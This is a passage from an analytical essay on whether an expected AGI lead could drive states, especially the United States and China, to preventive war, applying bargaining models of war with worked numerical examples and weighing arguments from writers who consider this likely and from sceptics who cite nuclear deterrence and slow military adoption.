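Suppose instead that victory gives the declining state the whole stake for n years, after which the rival recovers, gets AGI and leaves the declining state with nothing. Those n years are worth 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). With c at 2, attacking is worth 7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) − 2. A state certain to face AGI next year can get 1 by waiting. Attacking is worth about 0.87 if victory lasts five years and about 1.28 if it lasts six, so victory has to last at least six years for attacking to be better than waiting.

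If c is 5, the delay has to last nineteen years. Organski and Kugler estimate that the losers of major wars have taken about that long to recover, and it is a very long time to hold back a technology that several countries are developing.

In a related criticism, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that commitment-problem models do not explain how fighting removes the problem unless it destroys one side completely. A rival that survives can rise again, and its promises are no more credible than before.

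A limited strike might delay the rival for less time than a war would, but at a much lower cost. Suppose the shift in power is sure to happen, and a strike has a 0.7 chance of postponing it by three years, during which the declining state keeps the whole stake. A failed strike changes nothing. The extra three years are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.44, and multiplying by the 0.7 chance of success gives about 1.7. The strike is therefore worthwhile if its cost, including any retaliation, is below 1.7. This makes covert sabotage easier to justify than war, but the case depends on the rival not escalating, and the state would face the same decision again three years later.

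### If being overtaken is worse than losing the stake

In the example, being overtaken is worth zero. A government might instead expect its rival to destroy it whatever it conceded, leaving it no choice after the shift but to fight at bad odds. If c is 6, that war is worth 1 − 6 = −5. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × [(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−5)] = 1.9 − 5.4q, so a state that would never have attacked in the original example now attacks if q is above about 17 percent.

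Fearon's condition without its limit applies to a state that is certain of both the shift and the later war. Such a state will bear the cost of war whether it fights now or later, and waiting a year saves it only a tenth of that cost, so it would attack now at any cost up to 51.

| Cost of war (c) | Value of war now | Attacks if chance of shift exceeds | Years a victory must last if the shift is certain | Attacks if chance of shift exceeds, when it expects to have to fight after the shift |
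|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 11% | 6 | 9% |
| 5 | 2 | 44% | 19 | 15% |
| 6 | 1 | never | no length is enough | 17% |
| 10 | −3 | never | no length is enough | 49% |

In the bottom row, war is far worse than surrendering the whole stake, but a state may still choose it if it expects something worse. Beliefs about what a rival would do with AGI can therefore matter more than beliefs about when AGI will arrive. When war costs are high, a state that expects to survive on poor terms has no reason to attack at any probability. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and ranks commitment problems as the larger of his two sources of war risk before one state builds it.

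### Large and rapid shifts

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) generalises Fearon's result. A deal breaks down when the amount one side could secure by force grows within a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what both sides together save by not fighting. Whether a deal breaks down therefore depends on the speed of the shift as well as its size.

Powell assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction d of the stake. If both sides care almost as much about next year as this year, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the one-year increase in its rival's chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of the stake, a deal fails once the shift exceeds about 11 percentage points in a year. A 60-point shift in one year would therefore lead to an attack. If the same shift were spread evenly over ten years, it would be six points a year, and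 the rising state could offer the declining state enough each year to prevent an attack. Gradual AI progress could therefore produce the same eventual power shift as an intelligence explosion while still leaving room for a deal every year.

The terms after the shift also depend on which state has more bargaining power. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes all the demands and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps those savings. With the worked example's odds and discount factor, and if the shift is certain, the declining state would then attack only if war destroyed less than about a third of the stake, equivalent to a cost of about 2.4, compared with 6 in Fearon's version. A state that expects even a strong rival to share the gains from peace has much less reason to attack.

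Powell finds the same mechanism in preemptive attacks. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives the other side that advantage, which is in effect a sudden power shift. He also finds it in disputes over things that are themselves sources of power. In Fearon's account, the Finns refused Stalin's demands in 1939 partly because they expected him to use any gain to press for more. A deal on computing power could face the same problem, since a state that gave up chips might find it harder to resist the next demand. In Fearon's model of such disputes, as Powell explains it, bargaining can succeed if the sides can trade in small steps, but it fails if one concession shifts power enough.

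Better information does not solve these problems. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. In models where only uncertainty causes war, learning the truth should have made a settlement easier. He adds that a state may choose war because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. The worked example leaves out the cost of deterrence, which could be large in a long AI race.

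### Shifts that come from hidden investment

Fearon's model takes the power shift as given, as if it came from economic growth. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the government from investing, and peace holds. If the investment might stay hidden, the government may try to present its new strength as an accomplished fact, and its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence of an investment.

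In the formal model, there is no danger of preventive war in two cases. A state has no reason to arm if the project costs more than the added strength is worth, and its rival has no reason to attack if a preventive war would destroy more than the power shift is worth. Debs and Monteiro's problem arises when the gain from arming exceeds both the cost of the project and the destruction from war, and the rival might fail to detect the project.

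In the worked example, AGI would raise the rising state's expected winnings in a war from 3 to 9, a gain of 5.4 after a year's discounting. Suppose the project costs 1 and yields nothing if the other side discovers it. The rising state has a reason to try unless its chance of being caught is above about 81 percent, so moderately good intelligence gathering by the other side would not deter it.

AI fits this account only partly. A nuclear weapons programme costs a state money, but companies build AI because they expect to profit from it. The threat of attack would have to deter profitable investment, and evidence of a large project would do little to show whether its purpose was military.

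### Uncertain progress towards a weapon

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that pursues a weapon while its rival watches with imperfect intelligence. Neither side can predict when the programme will clear its technical hurdles. Unless the two reach a non-proliferation agreement, the rival attacks only once the weapon seems close. The timing of the programme's advances and of their discovery depends on chance, so the same two states with the same aims could end up with a weapon that takes the rival by surprise, a crisis that fades or a war.

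The longer a state goes without news of a rival's programme, the more it suspects progress. Suppose the programme must clear two hurdles, with a 20 percent chance a year of clearing each and a small chance of clearing both at once. If the programme is known to have started from nothing, the formula in Bas and Coe's appendix puts the chance that it has since passed the first hurdle at 17 percent after one year without intelligence and 50 percent after five.

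These figures can be combined only roughly with the worked example's 11 percent threshold, because the two models differ in who makes the offers. A programme at the first hurdle has a 4 percent chance of producing the weapon in the coming year, so the watching state would tolerate it. At the second hurdle the chance is 20 percent, and the state would attack. After five years without news, it would put the chance at 12 percent and attack, even though there would be an even chance that the programme was still at the first hurdle.

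Now suppose the last hurdle is easier, with a 50 percent chance of clearing it each year. Even a programme known to be at the first hurdle then has a 10 percent chance of producing the weapon in the coming year. After one year without news, that chance rises to 14 percent and the watching state attacks, even though the programme is almost 90 percent likely to still be at the first hurdle. An intelligence explosion would similarly shorten the last stage of AGI development. A government that expected one would have to act earlier, on weaker evidence, and would more often be wrong.

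Bas and Coe also find that slowing a programme down, or monitoring it better, can encourage proliferation. A government that thinks it has plenty of time, or trusts its intelligence to warn it, has less reason to attack early. Its threat of war is then less credible, so the other state has less reason to accept a deal or keep to one. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* notes that the same measure may discourage one state and encourage another, and that sabotage can backfire. Export controls on chips and closer surveillance of AI laboratories could have similar side effects if they persuaded a leading state that it could safely wait.

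## The case that a rival's expected AGI lead creates pressure to attack

In the bargaining model, a rational state may attack early if it expects its rival to gain so much power so quickly that the rival could not compensate it for the shift, or if it expects to have to fight later no matter what it concedes. Writers who consider the AGI race dangerous argue that AGI could create either situation. Their argument has four steps.

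1. Once AI systems can do AI research, the leading country's progress speeds up, and a small lead becomes a large one.
2. The leader can turn that lead into a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The follower cannot rely on the leader's promises about how it will use the advantage.
4. The follower therefore has a reason to act before the leader gets that far, and a leader that expects others to catch up has a reason to act before they do.

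A government does not have to be certain of any of this to feel pressure to attack. In the worked example with a war cost of 6, a chance of just over 17 percent was enough for a state that expected to have to fight after the shift.

### Speed, size and permanence

Suppose the leader's first year of progress takes twelve months. AI then takes over more of the research, so the next year's worth of progress takes six months, the one after that takes three, and so on. A follower repeats every step three months later. After twelve months, the follower is three months' worth of progress behind. After 21 months it is a full year's worth behind, and after a little over 23 months it is more than two years' worth behind, although the delay is still only three months.

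Many experts expect some acceleration of this kind. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. These are only forecasts, but AGI seems more likely to meet the speed condition for a dangerous window than any of the others, because AI already helps improve AI.

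There is less evidence that the shift in military power would be large enough. Some analysts discussed by Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could locate and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). His example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch one in return. That would be a great advantage, but the victim would still have its nuclear weapons.

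A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, argues that a country with the only AGI might be able to win a war at once. It could put the equivalent of a nation of geniuses to work on hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons, deploy millions of expertly piloted combat drones and overwhelm its enemies' cyber defences. But the country would first have to build the drones and missiles, which takes factories and time. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, stresses that a state would have to convert AGI into wealth and military power, which might sometimes prove unworkable. A decisive advantage is therefore possible, but so far writers have assumed it more than they have shown it.

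The assumption that the lead would last is the weakest. In the example above, if the leader's progress levelled off, the follower would reach the same level three months later. The lead would become permanent only if the leader used those three months to disarm its rival, wreck its AI projects or dictate terms. Espionage could also shorten the lead. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes that the leading AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers from stealing their systems. He therefore expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by the computing power they have to run what they steal.

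Whether the lead lasts would depend partly on how the leader used it. This gives the follower little reassurance, because a leader that wanted to stay ahead would have to move against the follower while it still could.

### Why the leader's promises would not be enough

A leader could promise not to use its advantage in this way. Negele and colleagues argue that some states without AGI would still see the prospect as an existential threat, because nothing could credibly guarantee that states with AGI would respect their core interests, or even their political and physical survival. AGI may make this commitment problem worse. A rising economic power usually gains strength over decades, so other states can see how it behaves, but a rapid AI transition would give them almost no record to go on.

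The follower would also have to trust the leader to keep control of its own AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes loss of control more likely, because it takes time and money away from safety research and encourages developers to loosen restraints. A follower that shared this worry might want to stop the leader's project even if it believed the leader's government meant well. Promises about the government's intentions would not reassure it, because the danger would come from the AI system.

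A state with these fears could race, sabotage the leader's project or go to war. Negele and colleagues add that it could hamper the project with export controls, and they point out that states have rarely started preventive wars.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that anyone who wants the United States to race should take the danger of provoking an attack seriously. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. If both assumptions are true, China has good reason to fear an American lead, and a race raises the risk of war between the two. It would therefore be inconsistent to justify a race by AGI's military importance while assuming that AGI matters too little for China to fight over. An advocate of racing could still argue that China does not believe in the advantage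 or has no effective way to stop the American project.

### Fear of losing the nuclear deterrent

Nuclear weapons currently prevent either superpower from conquering the other, whatever the balance of their other forces. They are the main obstacle to a dangerous window, so the most serious version of the argument concerns the security of nuclear forces. Brundage warns that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it believed a rival was close to building AI that could instantly neutralise its nuclear deterrent or give the rival an unstoppable cyber weapon. He calls this "preemptive war", although the attack he describes would be preventive. He adds that a massive gap in economic growth rates could also prompt such an attack.

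A nuclear-armed state that expects a rival to reach AGI first would still have its deterrent, but might expect to lose it within a year. It could attack while its nuclear threats were still credible, or use those threats to demand that the rival stop developing AGI. Either course would create a crisis between nuclear powers. Making the demand would be less violent at first, but the state would have to convince its rival that it would accept nuclear war over a research project.

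Brundage thinks the usual reasons for expecting restraint are weaker for AI. The Cold War became fairly stable only after the two sides had spent a long time developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction, investing in diplomacy and opening military channels. Relative positions in AI could change within weeks or months, as they regularly do among AI companies. He also cites the companies as an example of worst-case thinking, since they often distrust each other and some define themselves in opposition to their competitors.

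He boldly predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The argument about fear could hold even if that date is wrong, but only if a government believes that AI is about to threaten its nuclear forces. James Fearon, in the same volume, doubts that AI will ever pose such a threat.

Even an unjustified fear could be dangerous during a crisis over something else. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so the two sides are likely to disagree about who is stronger. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had hacked its systems. Both could then expect to win, and a state that feared for its deterrent might be quick to fire.

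### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash take rapid progress towards AGI as given and ask what would make a government use force because of it. They circulated a working paper version in May 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025).

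- The expected shift in the balance of power. What matters for AGI is how large the shift would be, how quickly it would come and how long the first country's advantage would last.
- The effectiveness of preventive strategies. A government has to believe that sabotage, a limited strike or a war would stop the rival's project, or at least delay it for long enough to matter.
- The costs of those strategies. Between the United States and China, the largest is the risk of nuclear war.
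- The perceived inevitability of conflict with the rival. This covers both a future attack and excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

In the bargaining model, the first variable corresponds to the change in each side's chance of winning, and the third to the cost of war. The fourth determines whether a state expects to survive on poor terms or have to fight. The basic model leaves out the second because it assumes that victory ends the threat for good.

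The study finds that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. Attack is less likely if AGI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants in RAND exercises who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage also favoured a more aggressive response.

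Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders need to understand how powerful AI may become, but those who believe this may be more willing to attack. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it could discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure.

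Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios in which pressure to attack preventively might lead to war, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They argue that for a government to take that risk, its leaders would have to believe that AGI was about to shift the balance of power decisively and irrevocably, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent it, and that they could use force without starting a general war.

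A government would struggle to hold all of these beliefs at once, which helps explain why the authors rate war unlikely. If it thinks its enemy is bent on destroying it, it has little reason to expect a mild response to an attack on that enemy's most valuable project. It could hold both beliefs if it trusted its own nuclear weapons to limit the response. But if those weapons would still deter the enemy once it had AGI, being overtaken would be much less frightening. Holding all of these beliefs makes most sense for a state that trusts its deterrent now but expects to lose it soon, which is the case Brundage describes.

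### Why a leader about to be caught may be likelier to attack

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. This may seem surprising, since the follower has more to fear, but the four variables suggest several reasons for it.

The first reason is that a country that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and can estimate how much a rival would gain from it. Before anyone has AGI, a follower that wants to attack must rely on a forecast about something nobody has seen working, and it may not notice how close its rival is until too late.

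The leader may also expect its attack to work better, and with smaller losses, than an attack by the follower would. It could use AGI to plan cyberattacks, find targets and protect its own systems. The follower would be attacking a country that was already ahead in AI and that might recover quickly or retaliate with new weapons. In the earlier worked example, a victory had to last at least six years to be worth a war. But a leader whose research was accelerating might need to delay its rival by only a few months, if it could use that time to make its lead permanent.

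In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this temptation with the American nuclear monopoly that began in 1945. The United States could have tried to keep its monopoly by threatening to bomb the industry behind any rival nuclear programme, and doing so if necessary. Bostrom notes that some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured such a policy. He also expects that a powerful state might destroy a foreign superintelligence project it could not acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. The United States and China do not meet that condition as long as their nuclear forces can survive an attack. The LawAI commentary extends the temptation from sabotage to conquest, suggesting that a country with AGI might attack its rivals outright before they got AGI themselves.

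A leader also has reasons to hold back. It is already ahead, so it has more to lose from a war than a desperate follower does. Preserving a monopoly may also be a much larger task than preventing one, because a follower might need to stop only one project, while a leader would have to keep stopping every country that could build AGI. And a second AGI might bring only parity, which American leaders accepted in the 1950s. The finding is a comparison between two unlikely events, and it depends on the leader believing that its monopoly is worth more than peace with a roughly equal rival.

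Some American analysts have begun to plan for such a case. CNAS's report divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. It recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. In that scenario, the United States would be about to lose its lead. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the report as suggesting such strikes and says that critics widely called the idea reckless. An exercise is far short of a decision to attack, and CNAS also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal China's AGI if China gets there first, which could be less risky than war for a state with good spies.

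### Doubts about preventive war, and Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues take the danger seriously but give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's AI programme may not be feasible, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Both leading countries also have nuclear weapons, and they find it hard to imagine either going to war with the other over activity that looks harmless. A company training a model in a data centre looks much more like ordinary business than like a missile deployment.

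Their counterexample is the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States did risk nuclear war. They think states might take a similar risk to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if the rival's AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The comparison is imperfect because in 1962 American officials had photographs of the missiles and knew what they could do. An intelligence explosion would be harder to recognise, and officials could only predict its military consequences.

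China might nevertheless learn of an American lead quickly. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that China will probably monitor American AI development closely and that American projects are probably not secure enough to hide their progress. It therefore treats two questions as closely related: whether an American superintelligence would disempower China, and whether China would believe that it would. However, the paper also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

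This scepticism makes an early attack less likely but could make a late crisis more dangerous. A government that dismissed AGI for years and then saw clear evidence of it would have little time to study its options or negotiate.

This general fear could lead to a war over Taiwan. The island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would increase the tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Such a war could start without a direct attack on anyone's AI. China already claims the island, and slowing American AI would be one more reason to move against it. China would also lose less than the United States from a halt in chip production if export controls had already cut it off from the best Taiwanese chips. The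 United States would have a stronger reason to fight for the island if it thought the chips would decide who reached AGI first.

The pressure to attack Taiwan depends on how far away AGI seems. Losing Taiwan's chip factories would cut off new chips but leave existing data centres running. If China expected American AGI within months, seizing or blockading Taiwan would probably come too late to prevent it. If China expected a race of five or ten years, in which each side needed several more generations of chips, the factories would be a much more valuable target, though both governments would also have more time to bargain.

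## The case that AGI will not create such pressure

A rival's expected AGI lead would create strong pressure to attack only if AGI offered a large military advantage, that advantage came quickly, and leaders took the forecast seriously enough to risk a war over it. Sceptics dispute all three conditions. Their best argument is that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that had fallen far behind in AI.

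### Why nuclear deterrence would survive

James Fearon built the bargaining model that explains how a power shift can lead to war, but he doubts that AGI would cause such a shift between nuclear powers. His chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's argument in the 1960s that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a country could use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A nuclear-armed country can therefore deter an invasion even if its forces and economy are smaller than its rival's.

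Fearon's example is North Korea. Its economy is tiny, and its population is less than half of South Korea's and 7 percent of America's. Before the nuclear age, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now its nuclear forces make an invasion too dangerous, and the United States, despite having thousands more warheads, has not been able to make the Kim regime stop building them. The example slightly overstates the effect of nuclear weapons, because North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles. But it supports Fearon's inference that a state leading in AI could grow enormously rich and still be unable to conquer a poor nuclear state.

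To escape this situation, the leader would need either a disarming first strike or a defence that stopped almost every warhead. The strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously. AGI might help find them, but the attack would still depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as planned. If it involved 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance of all of them succeeding would be about 37 percent. An attacker could improve those odds by aiming several weapons at each target. But nobody can rehearse such an attack under realistic conditions, so Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

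The defender could also keep making its weapons harder to find. Fearon draws on a book by Edward Geist, who argues that decoys can make the search as difficult as the defender likes, and that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer. Fearon expects nuclear states to protect their command systems from cyberattack by cutting them off more strictly from outside networks and by using random codes that sender and receiver hold on paper. Even if a cyberattack worked, the defender would eventually restore its communications, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then.

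A defence that stopped every warhead would be harder still. Missiles that change course unpredictably, mixed with cheap decoys, could overwhelm its sensors. A state whose missiles could not get through could instead release nuclear-armed underwater drones near its rival's ports, or smuggle small warheads into the rival's cities as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the great powers could still hide missile submarines in large lakes. Andrew Lim, who has written with Fearon on deterrence, suggests Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

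One can always imagine an AGI that defeats each of these countermeasures. Fearon calls this kind of debate "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He concedes that his argument would fail if an AGI were capable of highly effective mind control. But he adds that a country would gain little by racing to get such powers first, because no system of accountability would make it safe to trust even its own government with them.

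### What this means for a state that falls behind

If Fearon is right, the follower could survive and also resist blackmail over anything it considered vital. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. In the auction, the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent, so an AGI leader would have trouble forcing a nuclear rival to give up its independence.

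Powell's version of the bargaining model leads to the same conclusion. In it, no shift in power is large enough to cause an attack if war would destroy at least half of what the two sides are contesting. A full nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy more than that. The calculation assumes that the follower expects to survive on poor terms, and secure nuclear forces would allow it to expect that.

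The argument is strongest for a state that has hidden its forces well and has time to adapt. New submarines and delivery systems take years to build, which would delay the defender's countermeasures as well as the attacker's weapons. The defender has the easier task, since a few surviving warheads may be enough to deter an attack. But some remedies, such as hiding warheads in an adversary's cities, would alarm a government that discovered them. Fearon accepts that states might restore deterrence through an expensive and dangerous arms race. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but accepts that better first-strike options could make both sides more fearful in an intense crisis.

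Nuclear weapons protect a state's vital interests better than its lesser ones. Fearon thinks that the first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize disputed territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If China were first, better targeting could help it disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AGI could therefore lose something important without losing its independence, and states without nuclear weapons could lose much more. Over time, though, Fearon expects AGI to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, which better surveillance makes more dangerous.

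### Turning AGI into military power takes time

Armed forces are slow to change, which would delay their use of AGI. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (Henry and Shattuck, 2025) summarises a conference at Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Participants expected armed forces to adopt AI unevenly, as they had tanks and aircraft, with rival services and procurement offices contesting the changes. They thought the advantage would go to whoever could test AI reliably, maintain it and fit it into training, supply and doctrine (the agreed methods of fighting), rather than to whoever had the newest model.

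*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025), a Perry World House essay, classifies AGI as an information technology, which has no military effect until someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure. AGI could still cause a strategic surprise, as Stuxnet did when it slowed Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Stuxnet worked through existing machinery. Dumbacher also expects opponents to respond. In Ukraine, for example, both armies began flying drones on optical fibre to avoid radio jamming.

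Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends this point about adaptation. Firepower in a war between advanced armies destroys equipment so quickly that a force using AGI would need constant replacements, and factory output would limit its gains. Superior planning has limits too, because a sensible opponent avoids being predictable. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on French and British commanders misjudging where the main attack would come. AGI might have identified the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

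Weisiger adds that an army with AGI would have a smaller advantage over a modern army without it than over a backward one. Many of the benefits of speed would come from less advanced AI, which both sides could have. A country that won on the battlefield might still fail to get what it wanted, as the United States did in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar argument about society as a whole. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of change. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs will still need years of clinical trials. Similarly, AGI might design a better sensor for tracking submarines in a week, but a navy would still have to build it, test it at sea and install it across an ocean.

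Kapoor and colleagues also question how soon AI could take over AI research. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, but they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When their project tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This result is for 2026 agents and may not hold for later ones. They take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

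Their argument is less reassuring about a race than it first appears, because they do not treat bottlenecks as permanent. They ask whether drug testing, for instance, could become faster. A government that believed it was in a race for survival would have a strong reason to ask the same about weapons procurement. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe pressure to buy military AI faster than traditional procurement allows. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that published their study, warns that streamlined procurement may conflict with safeguards such as a legal review before anyone uses a system. A government that feared losing the race might drop those safeguards to buy faster.

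### How fast adoption has been so far

During the Cold War, armed forces often took years to make full use of technologies that already worked, such as early laser-guided bombs. Kreps (2025) argues in *AI on the Frontline* that AI has broken this pattern by moving from laboratory to combat in months. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for detecting objects in video, went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year. Developers of Ukraine's Delta system, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors, delivered updates within days while units were fighting.

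Doctrine and training have not kept up with deployment. India deployed its Akashteer air-defence system in 2024 before finishing the procedures for using it. Kreps worries that forces will come to depend on tools that nobody has tested under jamming or deception. Rapid deployment may therefore add less strength than it seems to, though it could still frighten a rival that sees only the deployment.

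Most of her examples involve software that armed forces added to equipment they already had. AGI could probably spread at that speed in planning, targeting and cyberattack. Tracking every submarine or stopping every missile would threaten a nuclear deterrent most directly, but those capabilities would probably take much longer to deploy because they require vast amounts of new hardware.

Cyberattack is the main exception, because a state could use it without building many new weapons. Weisiger considers it the area where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. He points out that cyberattacks have never disabled an entire society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. That record covers only attacks planned by people, so it is weak evidence about AGI. His better argument is that the isolation of critical systems from outside networks would obstruct an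 AI attacker as well as a human one.

### Leaders may discount a danger they have never seen

A leader who started a preventive war over AGI would risk nuclear retaliation on the basis of a vague forecast. Participants at the Perry World House conference criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined, with shifting timelines and no clear account of what winning would mean. Several speakers said commercial interests were inflating the rhetoric, as they had with cyberwar a decade earlier. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, describes as hype the idea that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could open a window for a disarming preventive strike.

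Leaders could also believe in AGI and still doubt that a rival would gain much from it. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China's leaders might question whether Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private American company. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, argue that considerable uncertainty about how large any lead was and how long it would last would discourage drastic action. These doubts fit Mueller's observation that leaders tend not to knowingly take large risks when they go to war. According to Henry and Shattuck, participants generally thought preemptive strikes on data centres developing AGI were unlikely and considered cyberattacks and other hostile acts short of open war a more realistic danger.

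Relying on this scepticism to last would be unwise. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, which looks harder to defend after another year of rapid progress. But Lindsay's account of hype does not depend on that estimate. AI companies sell products by promising AGI, and defence contractors and procurement offices benefit from warnings that China or Russia may build it first. Lindsay therefore counts miscalculation based on high expectations of AI among the real dangers. Leaders who have never seen AGI may dismiss it, but they may also believe exaggerated claims because they have no experience to check them against.

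### Whether a false fear could still cause an attack

The sceptics mostly argue about what AGI will be able to do, whereas Mueller focuses on what leaders believe it will do. His argument holds even if Fearon is right about submarines and missile defence. Suppose a government's advisers tell it that a rival will be able to find all its submarines in two years. If they are wrong, the government can learn this only by waiting, which it might consider too dangerous. Weisiger accepts much of this. He expects preventive war over AGI to be unlikely to the extent that policymakers share his view of its limits, and he thinks military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe the inflated claims.

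A frightened government would still have better choices than war. It could disperse its launchers, build decoys and keep more submarines at sea. These measures would help if the threat was real and do far less harm than a war if it was imaginary. The rival would also have nuclear weapons, so attacking it could bring about the destruction the government feared. A false fear would therefore lead to a major attack only if the government also believed that its countermeasures would fail or come too late. Fearon's argument implies that, for most nuclear states, such a fear would be more likely to lead to an arms race than to a war. The exception is a government that expects a very fast shift in power and doubts that it can adapt in time.

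Nuclear deterrence does less to prevent smaller attacks. Mueller says preventive action could include cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers. Some of these would take few enough resources to be worth trying even with a low chance of success. A threat of nuclear retaliation would not be credible against them, and the victim might not know whom to blame. Neither side can be certain where the threshold for serious retaliation lies, so an attacker could cross it by mistake. Mueller is fairly optimistic about deterring major wars, but he observes that they usually owe a lot to bad decisions by clever, reasonably well-informed leaders.

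### What slow adoption leaves standing

Slow adoption is a good answer to the fear that a rival could announce AGI one day and win a conventional war the next. To use AGI in anything but a cyberattack, the rival would first have to produce equipment, train people and reorganise its forces. Slow adoption is a weaker answer to the fear of a later shift in power, because delaying the shift does not make it more gradual.

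Suppose both sides know that AGI will change nothing for five years and will then raise the rival's chance of winning by 60 percentage points in a single year. In the earlier example with a war cost of 2, the declining state valued receiving half the stake every year as much as fighting. It would therefore lose nothing by waiting through the first four years, as long as its rival kept offering half. In the fifth year, it would face the choice it would have faced immediately without the delay, and it would attack.

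If AGI instead changed the balance a little each year, the two sides could keep adjusting their deal. In the earlier example from Powell's model, the limit was about 11 points a year, so the two sides could reach a deal if a 60-point shift were spread evenly over six years, but not over five. The Perry World House paper gives some reason to expect the slower pattern, since uneven adoption and limited factory output would spread the change out, but it offers no estimate precise enough to tell five years from six.

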